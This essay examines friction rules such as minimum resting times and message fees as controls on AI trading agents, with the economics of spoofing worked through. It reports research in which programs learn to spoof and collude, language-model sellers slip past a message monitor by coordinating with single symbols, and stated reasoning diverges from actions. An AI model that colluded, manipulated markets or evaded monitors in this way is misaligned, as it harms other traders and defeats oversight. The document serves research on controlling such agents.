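# Friction rules that constrain AI agents without needing to understand them

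## What a friction rule is and why it needs no view of intent

A friction rule delays, caps, batches or charges for actions in an environment, whatever the actor's motive. Stock and futures exchanges have tried many such rules, because computer programs do most of the trading there and some of them trade in ways that hurt everyone else. Their experience is now relevant to AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out their own actions. Often nobody can reliably read an agent's reasons from its inner workings or from the explanations it gives. It is hard to apply a rule about motives to such an uninterpretable agent, but a rule about how fast or how often it may act is easier to apply because it depends only on what the agent does. Evidence is needed to determine whether such rules prevent much harm and how much they burden honest participants.

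### One false order

Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023) describe a typical case in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?* The highest price anyone will pay for a share is $99, and the lowest price at which anyone will sell is $100. A trader who wants to buy for less than $99 places a genuine order to buy at $98.75, then immediately places a much larger order to sell at a price between $99 and $100. Other participants see what looks like a heavy seller and lower their prices, while the trader cancels the large order before anyone can take it. Once the other buyers have dropped below $98.75, the trader's genuine order is the highest bid, and somebody sells to it. That seller gets 25 cents a share less than the $99 on offer a moment earlier.

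Both of the trader's orders are limit orders, which are offers to trade at a stated price or better. The order book is the exchange's list of limit orders still waiting to be filled. The gap between $99 and $100 is the spread, and the quantity on offer at or near those prices is the depth. The false order added depth on the selling side, but the trader never meant to sell.

Much of the genuine depth in an order book comes from market makers, traders who keep both buy and sell offers in the book and earn the spread between them. Their main risk is adverse selection, the loss from trading with someone better informed or faster. If the heavy seller in the example has heard bad news, a market maker who buys at $99 may soon own shares worth $97. Lowering the bid when a large sell order appears is therefore a sensible precaution, which is why the trick works.

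### What the law forbids

Spoofing is the illegal practice of showing orders one means to cancel, so that others misread supply or demand. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was the first American law to ban it by name, in commodity futures, and defines it by the trader's "intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". Layering is spoofing with several false orders at different prices, and regulators often use the two words interchangeably. Quote stuffing, also illegal, is a cruder method in which the trader floods the exchange with orders and cancellations to slow its systems or bury the orders that rivals need to see. The European Union's Market Abuse Regulation lists orders that disrupt or delay a trading system among its examples of manipulation, and the American futures regulator treats overloading a quotation system as a form of spoofing.

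Latency arbitrage, which means trading against out-of-date quotes, is legal. Suppose bad news lowers the price of a related future, and for a fraction of a second a market maker's bid of $99 is out of date. A fast trader sells to that bid before the market maker can withdraw it. Nobody has placed a false order, since the fast trader meant to trade and did. The practice still costs market makers money through adverse selection, and they recover it by widening the spread that everybody pays. Exchanges and economists designed many friction rules to counter latency arbitrage, not manipulation, so a study showing that such a rule works as designed is not evidence that it reduces spoofing.

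### Why intent matters, and where it fails

Traders routinely cancel orders. Market makers cancel whenever prices move, and most orders from fast traders never trade. Michael Coscia, a futures trader whom a jury convicted of spoofing and fraud, based his defence on this. He argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that no tangible measure separated his purpose from theirs, according to Shearman's *Seventh Circuit Upholds First Spoofing Conviction Against High-Frequency Trader*.

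The appeals court rejected the argument, distinguishing spoofing from lawful trading by the trader's intent. Some lawful orders are also likely to be cancelled. A fill-or-kill order, for example, is cancelled unless it trades immediately. According to The Hedge Fund Journal, the court reasoned that a person who places such an order wants it to trade if certain events occur, whereas a spoofer already intends to cancel the order when placing it. Two orders can look identical in the order book and differ only in the trader's intent.

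Prosecutors proved Coscia's intent with plenty of circumstantial evidence, which can be enough, as the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Coscia* (2017) confirms. According to Midpage's *United States v. Michael Coscia*, the scheme ran for about ten weeks, produced more than 450,000 large orders and earned about $1.4 million. On one exchange, about 36% of the small, genuine orders traded, compared with 0.08% of the large ones, according to Davis Polk's *Spoofing Rule Governing Commodities Trading Survives Constitutional Vagueness Challenge*. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy".

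A program that a firm trains by rewarding it for profit could arrive at the same pattern of large and small orders by trial and error, without anyone asking for a decoy. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) discusses this possibility using a case of spoofing that emerged among simulated traders. If a firm's program learned to spoof this way, an investigator could still find the lopsided fill rates but would find no instruction to the programmer, and it is unclear whose intention the fill rates would then be evidence of.

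In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl (2021) consider "black box" trading systems, which their developers and users cannot fully understand or predict. They argue that the concepts market-abuse law rests on, such as intent and causation, can "cease to function" when such a system acts by itself. Their later chapter, *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, separates four situations: someone deceives or hacks a trading program, the program malfunctions through poor design or control, its owner trains it to manipulate the market, or it learns to manipulate the market without any human wanting it to. In the first three, investigators can look for a culprit under ordinary law, though even a malicious owner can be hard to identify among the many people involved in the system. In the fourth, no one has the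 guilty mind that a criminal case requires. Authorities can also impose administrative penalties, but they must still tell abusive trading from legitimate trading.

The argument has limits. When Azzutti and colleagues wrote the chapter, the evidence that programs discover manipulation unaided came from laboratory simulations, and they left open how much human guidance programs need to discover it. Legislators could also remove the need to prove intent by making owners liable for what their programs do. But lawyers at Ropes & Gray (2026) still list proving intent to deceive among regulators' key challenges when an algorithm develops manipulative patterns by itself.

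Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, considered the problem in terms of financial stability. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?*, Hall (2024) imagined "Flo", a neural network that makes money by predicting what other traders will do. Flo might learn that unstable markets offer the largest profits, and so learn to make a shock worse. On a normal day, no one would be able to tell. Hall was describing a possible future and had not seen this behaviour in the market. Hall argues that the manager who deploys such a program is responsible for it, and that a manager who picks a complex network over a simpler model is responsible for whatever the difference between them causes. The speech does not argue that the law on intent breaks down.

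That settles who is to blame, but it does less to prevent the harm, because the manager may understand the program no better than the regulator does. Hall doubted that simplified explanations of a network would be enough, since one explanation can fit several networks that differ in subtle ways. He proposed training programs on the regulators' rule book and then testing whether they value compliance itself or merely "not getting caught". This test again depends on judging motive, and a program that values only not getting caught has every reason to pass it. Hall also wanted stop limits, human oversight and a kill switch, which do not depend on understanding the program.

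### What enforcement achieves

This matters because laws about intent do have an effect. The best evidence comes from the same study as the example of the false sell order. Brogaard and colleagues had data that few researchers see, covering every order in 127 Canadian stocks from May 2010 to July 2011. Each trader had a masked identity, so the researchers could link a suspicious order to the same trader's order on the other side of the book.

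They could not observe intent, so they used six filters on conduct. An order counted as spoofing if:

- the trader eventually deleted it;
- it improved on the best price then in the book;
- it followed within one second of a genuine order by the same trader on the opposite side;
- it was larger than that genuine order;
- the trader cancelled it within one second after the genuine order traded or was withdrawn;
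- the trader made no actual trade in the false order's direction during the same second.

The filters are strict and probably miss a lot of spoofing. Even so, the average stock had about 128 attempts a day, of which about five succeeded, meaning the genuine order traded. The activity was very uneven, and on the median day a stock had no successful spoofs.

Spoofers choose which stocks to target, so comparing stocks with more and less spoofing would be misleading. Brogaard and colleagues needed something that changed the amount of spoofing for reasons unrelated to the state of the market. They used 12 litigation releases in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced court cases about market manipulation. About 46% of the companies in the sample were also listed in the United States, where the SEC has authority over trading in their shares. The others were listed only in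 Canada.

The method is called difference-in-differences, and much of the research on exchange rules relies on it. The researcher takes the change in a group under a new rule and subtracts the change in a similar group not under it:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (untreated after − untreated before)

If spoofing falls by five orders a day in the cross-listed stocks and by three in the Canada-only stocks, the estimated effect of the rule is a fall of two orders a day, because the other three would presumably have gone anyway. The estimate is right only if spoofing would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the rule.

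In the five days after a release, spoofing in the cross-listed stocks fell by 0.19 standard deviations relative to the others. Converted with the sample's own figures, that is roughly 2.4 fewer successful spoofs per stock per day, against an average of 4.65. The authors then used only the part of the variation in spoofing that the releases predicted, and asked what it did to the market. An increase of one standard deviation in spoofing raised:

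- volatility from minute to minute by about 12%;
- the effective spread, which measures what traders actually pay relative to the midpoint between the best prices, by 65%;
- the realized spread, a rough measure of what those who supply liquidity earn, by 33%;
- the pricing error, an estimate of how far prices stray from their efficient level, by 26%.

The quoted spread, the gap visible in the order book, showed no clear change. A false order placed inside the spread makes the gap look narrower, but market makers widen the gap when they react to the order, so the two effects may cancel out. Measuring only the quoted spread would therefore have missed the harm from spoofing.

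The direction of these results is more convincing than their size. Multiplied together, the two steps imply that a handful of press releases cut effective spreads in the cross-listed stocks by about 12% for several days, which is a lot. The releases also concerned manipulation in general; one announced charges against four people over the shares of very small companies. If the releases also deterred other kinds of manipulation, the estimate of spoofing's harm includes harm done by those other kinds. The paper acknowledges that the data cannot test its crucial assumption, that the releases affected market quality only through the kind of manipulation it measured.

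A second comparison, around the Dodd-Frank Act, supports the same conclusion. Successful spoofs in cross-listed stocks fell by 1.26 standard deviations, relative to Canada-only stocks, after the Senate passed the bill on 20 May 2010. But the baseline is weak because the period before the vote lasts only about two and a half weeks and includes the "flash crash" of 6 May, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

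So enforcement deters, at least for a few days at a time, because people read the news and fear prosecution. A firm with the same fear can retrain a learned program or switch it off, but only if someone there recognises what the program is doing. That is difficult when the program is uninterpretable.

### Delay, cap, batch, charge

A friction rule instead changes the cost of the false sell order, regardless of who sends it or why. Friction rules come in four forms.

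An exchange can make traders wait a minimum time before cancelling a new order. The large offer at, say, $99.50 then has to stay open to buyers for that time, and the trader, who planned to buy, may end up selling many shares. Other delays hold incoming orders briefly or stop all trading for a while.

A cap limits how many orders a participant may send, how large they may be, or how much they can affect prices. The caps in *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a test of controls on automated traders, limit how far displayed orders can move the price, so a large fake order alarms other traders less.

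Under a batch rule, the exchange collects orders over an interval and fills them together at one price. A trader then gains nothing by arriving first within the interval, which makes latency arbitrage less profitable. The rule's effect on spoofing depends on how much traders can see and cancel while the batch is open.

A charge is a fee on messages, often only on those beyond some multiple of a participant's trades. Coscia's program sent hundreds of thousands of large orders, and almost none of them traded. A fee on each cancellation would have reduced the $1.4 million he made, without anyone having to testify that the orders were decoys.

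Because these rules ignore motive, they harm honest traders too. A market maker who hears bad news also needs to cancel the $99 bid quickly. A minimum time before cancellation keeps that bid in the book, where a faster trader can sell to it, and the market maker will likely respond by widening the spread or offering a smaller quantity. The rule may then have reduced spoofing but increased latency arbitrage and worsened liquidity. A speed bump that delays only orders about to trade against the book could do nearly the reverse. It gives the market maker time to withdraw a stale bid, but it does nothing about the false sell order, which only has to sit in the book and be seen.

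## How trading programs learn to manipulate and collude

In simulated markets, programs rewarded only for profit have learned to manipulate prices. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to prefer the actions that earned higher rewards. A program that assembles a trick from ordinary orders has discovered much more than one that picks it from a list the researchers supplied, so its behavior is better evidence about real markets.

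### From ready-made tricks to ordinary orders

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trading program that is given manipulative actions and only has to learn when to use them. The program moves around a small grid in which each cell is a level of portfolio growth, and a blocked cell represents a contract that is hard to buy because few people are trading it. It can buy and sell honestly or use "manipulative" versions of the same actions, which move the block out of the way. When honest and manipulative actions cost the same, spoofing was among the best choices in most cells, and from one cell it let the program reach the target in two steps instead of four. The model shows the incentive to spoof clearly, but it assumes that spoofing works. Fines stopped the spoofing, but only because the researchers had labelled the manipulative actions in advance.

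In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) trained a trading program without labels. The program could buy at the going price, place a large bid slightly below it, sell, cancel, refresh its bid or do nothing. Its reward was its realised profit minus a small cost for each message it sent to the exchange. It traded against 1,000 simple traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the balance of buy and sell orders in the book.

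The program came to behave like a spoofer Byrd had written by hand. A detector trained on the hand-written version gave it an average score of 0.755 out of 1, compared with 0.842 for a scripted spoofer and zero for a scripted honest trader. Its average profit ranged from about $24,000 to $121,000 a day, depending on the size of its bids. A version that could not place waiting bids or cancel anything earned about $400 a day and never spoofed. The size of these profits is weak evidence about real markets, because they came mostly from ten traders who followed a fixed rule and were easy to fool. The spoofing program also had rare but enormous losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when its false orders traded by accident.

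A year later, Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, asked what any successful learning program would end up doing in a given market. Their program is a market maker built to avoid holding a large inventory. It can post a small or a large limit order on either side of the book, trade immediately, or wait. Spoofing occurs only as a sequence of these actions, when the program posts a large order on one side and follows it with an order on the other.

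The market's reactions in the study came from Nasdaq data for April 2023. When sell orders dominated the book in Apple shares, a bid at the best price had a 22% chance of trading within one second, compared with 15% when the book was balanced. A large false sell order therefore helps a buyer even if the price does not move. In all six stocks examined, the best strategy included spoofing for market makers within some range of tolerance for inventory, and those who minded inventory less spoofed more. Narrower spreads made spoofing less attractive. When two market makers' programs trained while trading in the same market, they learned to exploit each other's false orders instead of interfering with each other.

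Cartea and colleagues assume that at most one unit of the large order can trade, which makes spoofing look safer than it is, because a real spoofer could end up with the whole amount. They also found that the program sometimes stands to gain if its large order trades, because the lopsided book will help it reverse the position quickly at a profit. The legal definition of spoofing does not cover this incentive, and a rule that makes false orders more likely to trade would not deter the program in such cases.

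### Manipulation with real trades

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a program that places no false orders at all. It makes money by buying and selling in a way that moves the price. In their model, the price after each step is:

new price = old price + θ · sign(v) · |v|^δ + noise

Here v is the quantity traded in the step, positive for a purchase and negative for a sale, so purchases raise the price and sales lower it. θ sets the size of this permanent impact, and δ, between 0 and 1, sets how it grows with quantity. The trader pays the old price plus κv per unit, where κ sets the cost of trading quickly, which adds κv² to the cost of the step. The trader must start and end with no holdings, a round trip, so any expected profit comes from its own effect on the price.

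The value of δ makes manipulation possible. It is set at 0.1, so a trade six times as large moves the price only about 1.2 times as far. A trader can push the price up by buying slowly in many small pieces, then sell the same total in a few large pieces, which pushes the price down much less. This strategy of buying on the way up and selling near the top is known as pump and dump.

The program had none of this information. Its only inputs were its holdings, the time and the current price, and it trained for 500 rounds of 21 steps each. It learned to buy for 20 steps and sell everything in the last. In 1,000 test rounds, it made a statistically significant profit when the volatility of the price, σ, was 0.002 or 0.003 per step, less than a fifth of the realistic level. At the realistic level of 0.0168, which the researchers derived from Microsoft's share price in April 2018, its profit was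 indistinguishable from zero.

The opportunity remains even when volatility is high, because random price movements average out and σ does not appear in the formula for expected profit. But high volatility makes the profit hard to detect with limited data. At σ = 0.0168, even a trader who knew the exact model could not show a statistically significant gain in 1,000 rounds.

Tsaknaki and colleagues also compared the program with a trader who knew the form of the model but had to estimate its parameters from past trades. With 500 past trades, the trader lost money on average at every level of volatility. With 5,000, the trader beat the program at the lowest volatility but did worse than the program at the middle level. When data are scarce, a program can profit from a market flaw without identifying it, and its owner may never identify it either.

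The manipulative pattern is slow trading in one direction followed by a sudden reversal. The reward and the rules supplied much of that pattern, so the phrase "discover price manipulation" overstates what the program did on its own. Its reward counted the value of each purchase as a gain, which pushed it towards buying, and when the researchers reversed the sign, it sold first instead. The round-trip rule then made it close its position at the end.

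### Two kinds of trading cost

The model is still useful for comparing friction rules, because two charges that look alike have quite different effects on it. Suppose the trader buys a quantity α in each of n steps, then sells everything at a constant speed in the remaining T − n. Tsaknaki and colleagues show that the expected profit is:

profit = A · α^(1+δ) − B · α²

A depends on θ, δ and the timing. B is κ multiplied by n + n²/(T − n). The most profitable speed is:

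α* = [(1 + δ)A / 2B]^(1/(1−δ))

The rest of this derivation is the present author's calculation and does not appear in the paper. Putting α* back into the profit formula gives:

best profit = ((1 − δ)/2) · A · [(1 + δ)A / 2B]^((1+δ)/(1−δ))

Only B contains κ, so the best profit is proportional to κ raised to the power −(1+δ)/(1−δ), which is about −1.22 at δ = 0.1. Doubling κ therefore divides the best profit by 2^1.22, or about 2.3. The best timing stays the same (18 steps of buying and three of selling with the paper's numbers), but the trader trades less than half as fast.

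Raising κ further keeps shrinking the profit but never eliminates it. When α is small, α² is much smaller than α^1.1, so there is always some small trade whose gain exceeds its cost.

Now add a charge of c for every unit bought or sold. The trader handles 2nα units in all, so the formula becomes:

profit = A · α^1.1 − B · α² − 2nc · α

The charge outweighs the gain on small trades because it shrinks more slowly than the gain as trades get smaller, and the κ term outweighs the gain on large trades. If c is high enough, the trader loses at every size. With the paper's numbers, a charge of about 0.0003 per unit removes the profit from every two-speed plan. This is a tenth of the typical random price movement in one step at σ = 0.003. Plans with more than two speeds earn more, so removing their profit would take a higher but still finite charge.

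The model leaves out the bid-ask spread, a cost of this kind that traders in real markets already pay. Some of the manipulation that is profitable in the model would therefore be unprofitable on a real exchange. A further charge would make trading more expensive for honest investors and probably reduce liquidity.

### What one spoofing cycle earns

A charge on volume does little against spoofing, since false orders are not supposed to trade. The profit from one cycle has different parts:

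expected profit = quantity bought × price displacement − chance that the false order trades × resulting loss − message charges

Suppose a false sell order lowers the price by one cent and the spoofer buys 1,000 shares, gaining $10. If the false order is for 10,000 shares and somebody buys them all at a price that loses the spoofer one cent per share, the loss is $100. Ignoring message charges, the spoofer breaks even when the chance of this loss is 10%.

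This assumes that the genuine order always trades, but in the Canadian data of Brogaard and colleagues, only about five in 128 attempts succeeded. At that rate, the average gain per attempt is about 39 cents, and the break-even chance falls to about 0.4%. Each attempt needs at least three messages (two orders and a cancellation), so a fee of 13 cents a message would take the whole average gain. The same fee would hardly affect a spoofer who succeeded every time.

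The main friction rules act on different parts of this account:

| Friction rule | Effect on one spoofing cycle |
|---|---|
| Minimum resting time | Raises the chance that the false order trades |
| Message fee | Raises the cost of every attempt, including failed ones |
| Order-to-trade limit | Caps the number of cycles and leaves the profit on each alone |
| Cap on order size | Reduces the price displacement, but also the possible loss |
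| Batch auction | Reduces the displacement if traders cannot see orders, or cannot cancel them, while the batch is open |
| Speed bump on orders that would trade at once | May lower the chance that the false order trades, because the spoofer has time to cancel |
| Circuit breaker | None, because a movement of one cent does not trigger it |

Nasdaq data from Cartea and colleagues give a rough idea of how long a resting time would have to be. When sell orders dominated Apple's order book, a sell order at the best price had a 4.5% chance of trading within half a second, 10.5% within one second and 44% within five. In the $10 example, the spoofer makes about $5.50 per cycle with a half-second resting time, loses about 50 cents with one second and loses $34 with five. For Cisco shares, the chance was still below 7% after five seconds, so the same spoofing would remain profitable. A single resting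 time for all stocks would be too short for some or needlessly long for others.

These figures probably overstate the danger to the spoofer, because they are for an ordinary order and the example assumes that an order is filled either completely or not at all. When the Apple book was tilted towards sellers, an order to buy immediately arrived about once every 17 seconds and averaged 146 shares. At that rate, buyers would take an average of about nine shares of a 10,000-share order in one second. A one-second resting time would deter this spoofer only if there were a real chance that a large trader would take the whole order, perhaps after recognising it as false.

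### Collusion without an agreement

Trading programs can collude without sending false orders or cancelling any. Tacit collusion usually means that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an agreement. Among traders with private information, it means that each trades less than they would in competition. If several traders know that a share is worth more than its price, each one's buying raises the price for all of them, so together they would earn more by buying less. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) gives exact figures for a standard market model with two such traders. In competition, each orders 0.71 units for every unit by which the asset's value differs from its average. In a cartel, each would order 0.53 units and earn an eighth more.

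Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, replaced the informed traders with learning programs. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected payoff from each action in each situation and updates it after every trade. They ended up earning profits above the competitive level, although they could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for a European Central Bank conference, explains that they did this in two ways, depending on the amount of random trading in the market.

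When there is little random trading, the price shows whether one of the programs has traded too aggressively. The programs learn that if the price passes a certain threshold, the others will start trading aggressively too and everyone's profits will fall. Each holds back to avoid this punishment.

With a lot of random trading, the cause is a shared learning error. An aggressive order sometimes loses money through bad luck. The program then lowers its estimate of that action's value and stops trying it, so it never corrects the estimate, even though the action was good on average. Because all the programs learn this way, they all become too cautious, and their joint profits look like those of a cartel. At intermediate levels of random trading, neither mechanism worked well and the programs competed.

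Both mechanisms reduced liquidity and made prices less informative, but the difference between them affects which rule would work. Punishment depends on traders noticing and responding to what others have done, so a rule that hides or delays that information might weaken it. Such a rule would not correct a shared learning error, because that error doesn't depend on traders responding to each other. According to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a review of research on how markets work, the learning error also persists in efficient markets, where punishment does not arise. A charge on volume could make matters worse, because it discourages aggressive trading, which the programs already do too little of.

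Tran and Yu tested whether trading programs enforce such a cartel. They copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for a single period, and compared how the other trader behaved in the two versions. With a lot of random trading, the Q-learning programs had moved 86% of the way from competitive to cartel-like trading, but the other trader did not react to the cheating, and cheating was profitable. This supports the explanation that learning errors cause the cartel-like trading. With little random trading, the other trader did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable, which only partly supports the explanation that punishment sustains the cartel. In a separate pricing game, where firms set prices for customers, Q-learning programs punished cheating effectively.

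Tran and Yu prompted language models to trade without telling them to punish cheats. None of them punished a cheat, and their profits were no higher than in competition. In the pricing game, several models wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, retaliated. Anyone relying on the models' written reasoning would have accused most of them of a strategy they never carried out. Prices and profits were not enough to identify a strategy either. Two pairs of specially trained models charged the same high prices and earned almost the same profits, but the models in one pair matched each other's price cuts, while those in the second pair did not react to cuts.

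### Programs that plan, and programs that talk

Basic Q-learning reacts to past results. In later work, Dou, Goldstein and Ji used programs that also anticipate how today's trades will change tomorrow's market. Goldstein reports that after good news these programs bought together, drove the price above the asset's true value, and then sold together to investors who buy because prices have been rising. The programs did this without communicating. Prices became more volatile and more prone to sudden reversals. Programs that only reacted to past results did not produce these bubbles.

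As in Byrd's experiment, the researchers had included traders whom the programs could exploit. Luohan Academy's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, a summary of a talk on the work, describes a market with investors who follow rising prices and arbitrageurs who can only partly correct them. Both kinds of trader exist in real markets, but the scheme's profits would depend on how many there are. Goldstein argues that such results should carry over well to real markets because programs, unlike human subjects, do not know that they are in an experiment. But even a program that behaves identically in both settings can earn different profits if the simulation's other traders are unrealistic.

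In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five language models acting as sellers and five acting as buyers traded metal in lots over 30 rounds. Each lot was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, and the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In the main experiment, all the traders were copies of GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has since replaced several times.

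Sellers coordinated more and asked for higher prices when they could send each other messages. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, although the margins of error overlap. Total seller profit was lower with messages, at about $451 compared with $613, also with wide margins of error, and according to the paper, sellers who colluded more often earned less. Without messages, the sellers did not keep their asking prices above $90 after the first ten rounds, so the experiment is better evidence of open collusion than of tacit collusion.

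Pressure from the chief executive had a larger effect. A message threatened to shut the sellers down if their profit margins were poor, and the average price rose to $96.26. The researchers count this as a move away from competition, but the benchmark is weak because, with five sellers offering one lot each and five buyers wanting one each, any price between $80 and $100 clears the market. A price of $96 could come from collusion or from five sellers who each hold out for a high price, a possibility Agrawal and colleagues also raise.

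Almost all of this evidence comes from simulations. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, found few studies of such agents trading together in a live market. It also concluded that reading a model's written reasoning is not enough to detect collusion, because the model whose reasoning best matched its actions still kept prices above the competitive level.

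Agrawal and colleagues also had a second model read the sellers' messages. When it found clear collusion, the sellers could send no more than five characters at a time. Average prices fell to $86.24, but the sellers also knew that they risked losing their trading licences, so the limit on messages may not have caused the drop. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single symbols, such as a downward arrow for a lower price. When the sellers also faced the chief executive's threat, the average price went back up to $96.16.

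## Minimum resting times

Under a minimum resting time, traders cannot cancel or change a new order until a set period has passed. This exposes both spoofers and honest market makers to unwanted trades, and how much each could lose depends on the length of the period.

### What the wait costs each side

Suppose a share trades at about $100 and, on average, someone sends an order to buy immediately every five seconds. If these buyers arrive at random, the chance that at least one comes within a resting time of T seconds is:

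chance of a buyer = 1 − e^(−T/5)

The spoofer in the earlier example gains $10 when a false offer of 10,000 shares lowers the price, and loses $100 if someone buys all the shares. We assume the worst case for the spoofer, in which the first buyer takes the whole order.

A market maker in the same share honestly offers 1,000 shares. Farmer and Skouras, in *Minimum resting times and transaction-to-order ratios*, an assessment for the British government's Foresight project on computer trading, derive what the market maker loses on average because the order cannot move:

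expected loss = σ · v · √(T / 2π)

Here v is the value of the order, $100,000, and σ is the typical price movement in one second, about 0.012% for a share that typically moves 2% in a day. In the formula, the market maker loses money only if the price rises, because a fast trader then buys at the old price just before the market maker can cancel.

| Resting time | Chance of a buyer | Spoofer's expected profit per cycle | Market maker's expected loss per order |
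|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 2.0% | $8.02 | $1.49 |
| 0.5 seconds | 9.5% | $0.48 | $3.32 |
| 1 second | 18.1% | −$8.13 | $4.70 |
| 5 seconds | 63.2% | −$53.21 | $10.51 |

For comparison, half of a one-cent spread on 1,000 shares is $5.

The spoofer's risk grows almost in proportion to the resting time at first, while the market maker's loss grows with the square root of that time. Shortening the wait from one second to a tenth of a second therefore removes 89% of the spoofer's risk but only 68% of the market maker's loss. On these assumptions, a very short resting time is a poor choice because it adds little risk for spoofers but still costs honest traders a good deal. The formula is least reliable at the shortest times, though, because real prices move in whole cents and often do not move at all in a tenth of a second.

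The spoofer can also reduce the risk by placing the false order further back in the queue. Exchanges usually fill the best-priced orders first and, at the same price, the oldest. Oxera's *What is the economic impact of the MiFID rules*, a consultancy's report for the same Foresight project, points out that an order some distance from the best price is unlikely to trade within a short resting time. In ten Nasdaq shares in 2009, the median order that eventually traded had waited ten seconds. In one Nasdaq share, orders inside the spread, which are ahead of all others, traded after an average of 400 milliseconds.

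The Canadian study of spoofing counted only false orders that improved on the best price, so a half-second rule would threaten that kind of spoofing. The rule would do much less against layering with orders further from the best price, if those orders still influence other traders.

### Europe's half-second rule

The European Commission suggested minimum resting times in December 2010, when it consulted on revising MiFID, the European Union's main law on securities trading. By October 2011 it had dropped the idea in favour of limits on the ratio of orders to trades. According to Oxera, the Commission thought that market makers need to update their orders constantly to keep spreads narrow, that any particular minimum period would be controversial, and that sophisticated traders might find ways to exploit it.

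Markus Ferber, the German politician who steered the law through the European Parliament, brought the rule back with a period of 500 milliseconds, Markets Media reported. The industry was already lobbying against resting times. In May 2012, two days before the deadline for amendments, the Futures and Options Association held a meeting to oppose them, according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Inside the European negotiations that could rein in HFT* (2012). The Parliament's economic committee nevertheless approved the package by 45 votes to none on 26 September, according to Flanagan's *What's In and What's Out in MiFID II* (2012). The full Parliament followed a month later, approving terms under which no one could cancel or modify an order during its first 500 milliseconds, according to Finextra's *European Parliament votes in favour of tougher rules to curb HFT*.

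Between the two votes, traders objected to the rule at a London conference that Flanagan (2012) covered in *Minimum Resting Time in Europe Is ‘Going To Be Awful’*. Owain Self of the bank UBS gave the example of a market maker in a fund that holds hundreds of shares. The value of the holdings could change thousands of times a second, but the market maker could update each quote only twice a second and would have to widen the spread to compensate. Michael Horan of the broker Pershing predicted "the same thing but slower", with fast traders competing to hit old quotes around the half-second mark.

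National governments still had to agree to the rule. Kay Swinburne, a British member of the European Parliament, told an industry forum that it was "unlikely" to survive, according to WatersTechnology's *MEP Says No to Minimum Resting Times*. MiFID II, the directive that the European Union adopted in 2014, contains no minimum resting time. It requires exchanges to be able to limit the ratio of unexecuted orders to trades, and it allows them to vary their fees for cancelled orders according to how long the orders stood, so they can charge for quick cancellations.

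### The dispute over the price of deterrence

The banks and brokers at the London conference had money at stake, but Farmer and Skouras made much the same argument. They wanted slower markets and believed that trading had long ago become too fast to benefit society, yet they called a minimum resting time "a terrible idea" unless it came with other reforms, chiefly frequent batch auctions.

They accepted that the rule would make spoofing "much harder" and that traders would benefit from quotes that stayed in place long enough to trade against. But they objected that it restrains those who post offers and not those who trade against them. Latency arbitrage would become more profitable, traders would spend even more on speed, and market makers would widen their spreads and post fewer orders.

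Farmer and Skouras applied their formula to a billion European share trades a year, averaging €20,000 each. They estimated that a one-second resting time would transfer about €940 million a year to fast traders, but considered anything from €100 million to €5 billion plausible. The Parliament's half-second resting time would transfer about €665 million by the same formula.

The estimate is large in total but comes to only 94 cents on a €20,000 trade. It is probably too high in one respect, because it assumes every trade is against an order that its owner could not yet cancel. In Oxera's Nasdaq data, at least half of the orders that traded had been in the book for ten seconds or more, so their owners could already have cancelled them under a one-second rule. Other simplifications lower the estimate, because real prices jump more often than the formula assumes and the rule itself might make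 them more volatile. Farmer and Skouras had no trading data and described their assessment as reasoning from first principles.

Dalko and Wang (2018), in *How Effective are the Order-to-Trade Ratio and Resting Time Regulations?*, judge resting times more favourably because they ask only whether a resting time or a limit on the order-to-trade ratio better deters spoofing. They prefer a resting time. A spoofer can satisfy a ratio limit with tiny genuine trades, since the ratio ignores the size of orders. Under a limit of 100 to 1, eleven trades of one share each would cover 1,000 false orders of 10,000 shares. Small trades do not get around a resting time, and the spoofer cannot be sure of cancelling the false orders before someone trades against them.

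Dalko and Wang acknowledge that a spoofer can get around the rule by placing false orders further from the best price or by moving to a share that trades less often. The Cisco figures in the previous section suggest that moving to another share would often work. Dalko and Wang's article relies on worked examples and contains no trading data. They agree with Farmer and Skouras about the direction of the rule's effect on spoofing, but do not weigh that effect against the cost to market makers.

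### A market maker who adapts

*Market Making with Minimum Resting Times* (Cartea and Wang, 2018), a mathematical study from Oxford, works out how a market maker would respond to that cost. The market maker chooses a spread δ, then posts an offer δ/2 above the share's current value and a bid δ/2 below it. It cannot move either one for T seconds. Buyers arrive at random during that time, and fewer of them take the offer if it is far above the current value.

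If the value rises by δ before the time is up, other market makers' new bids reach the old offer. The whole order then trades, at a loss of half a spread per share. Otherwise, the market maker cancels whatever is left. The chance of losing the whole order in this way is:

chance of a sweep = 2 · [1 − Φ(δ / σ√T)]

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and σ is now in dollars. At the volatility Cartea and Wang use, one cent in one second, an order with a one-cent spread has a 16% chance of being swept within half a second and a 32% chance within one second. The market maker would have to widen the spread to 1.4 cents to bring the one-second risk back to 16%. But a wider spread attracts fewer ordinary buyers, so the best spread balances the risk of a sweep against the loss of those buyers.

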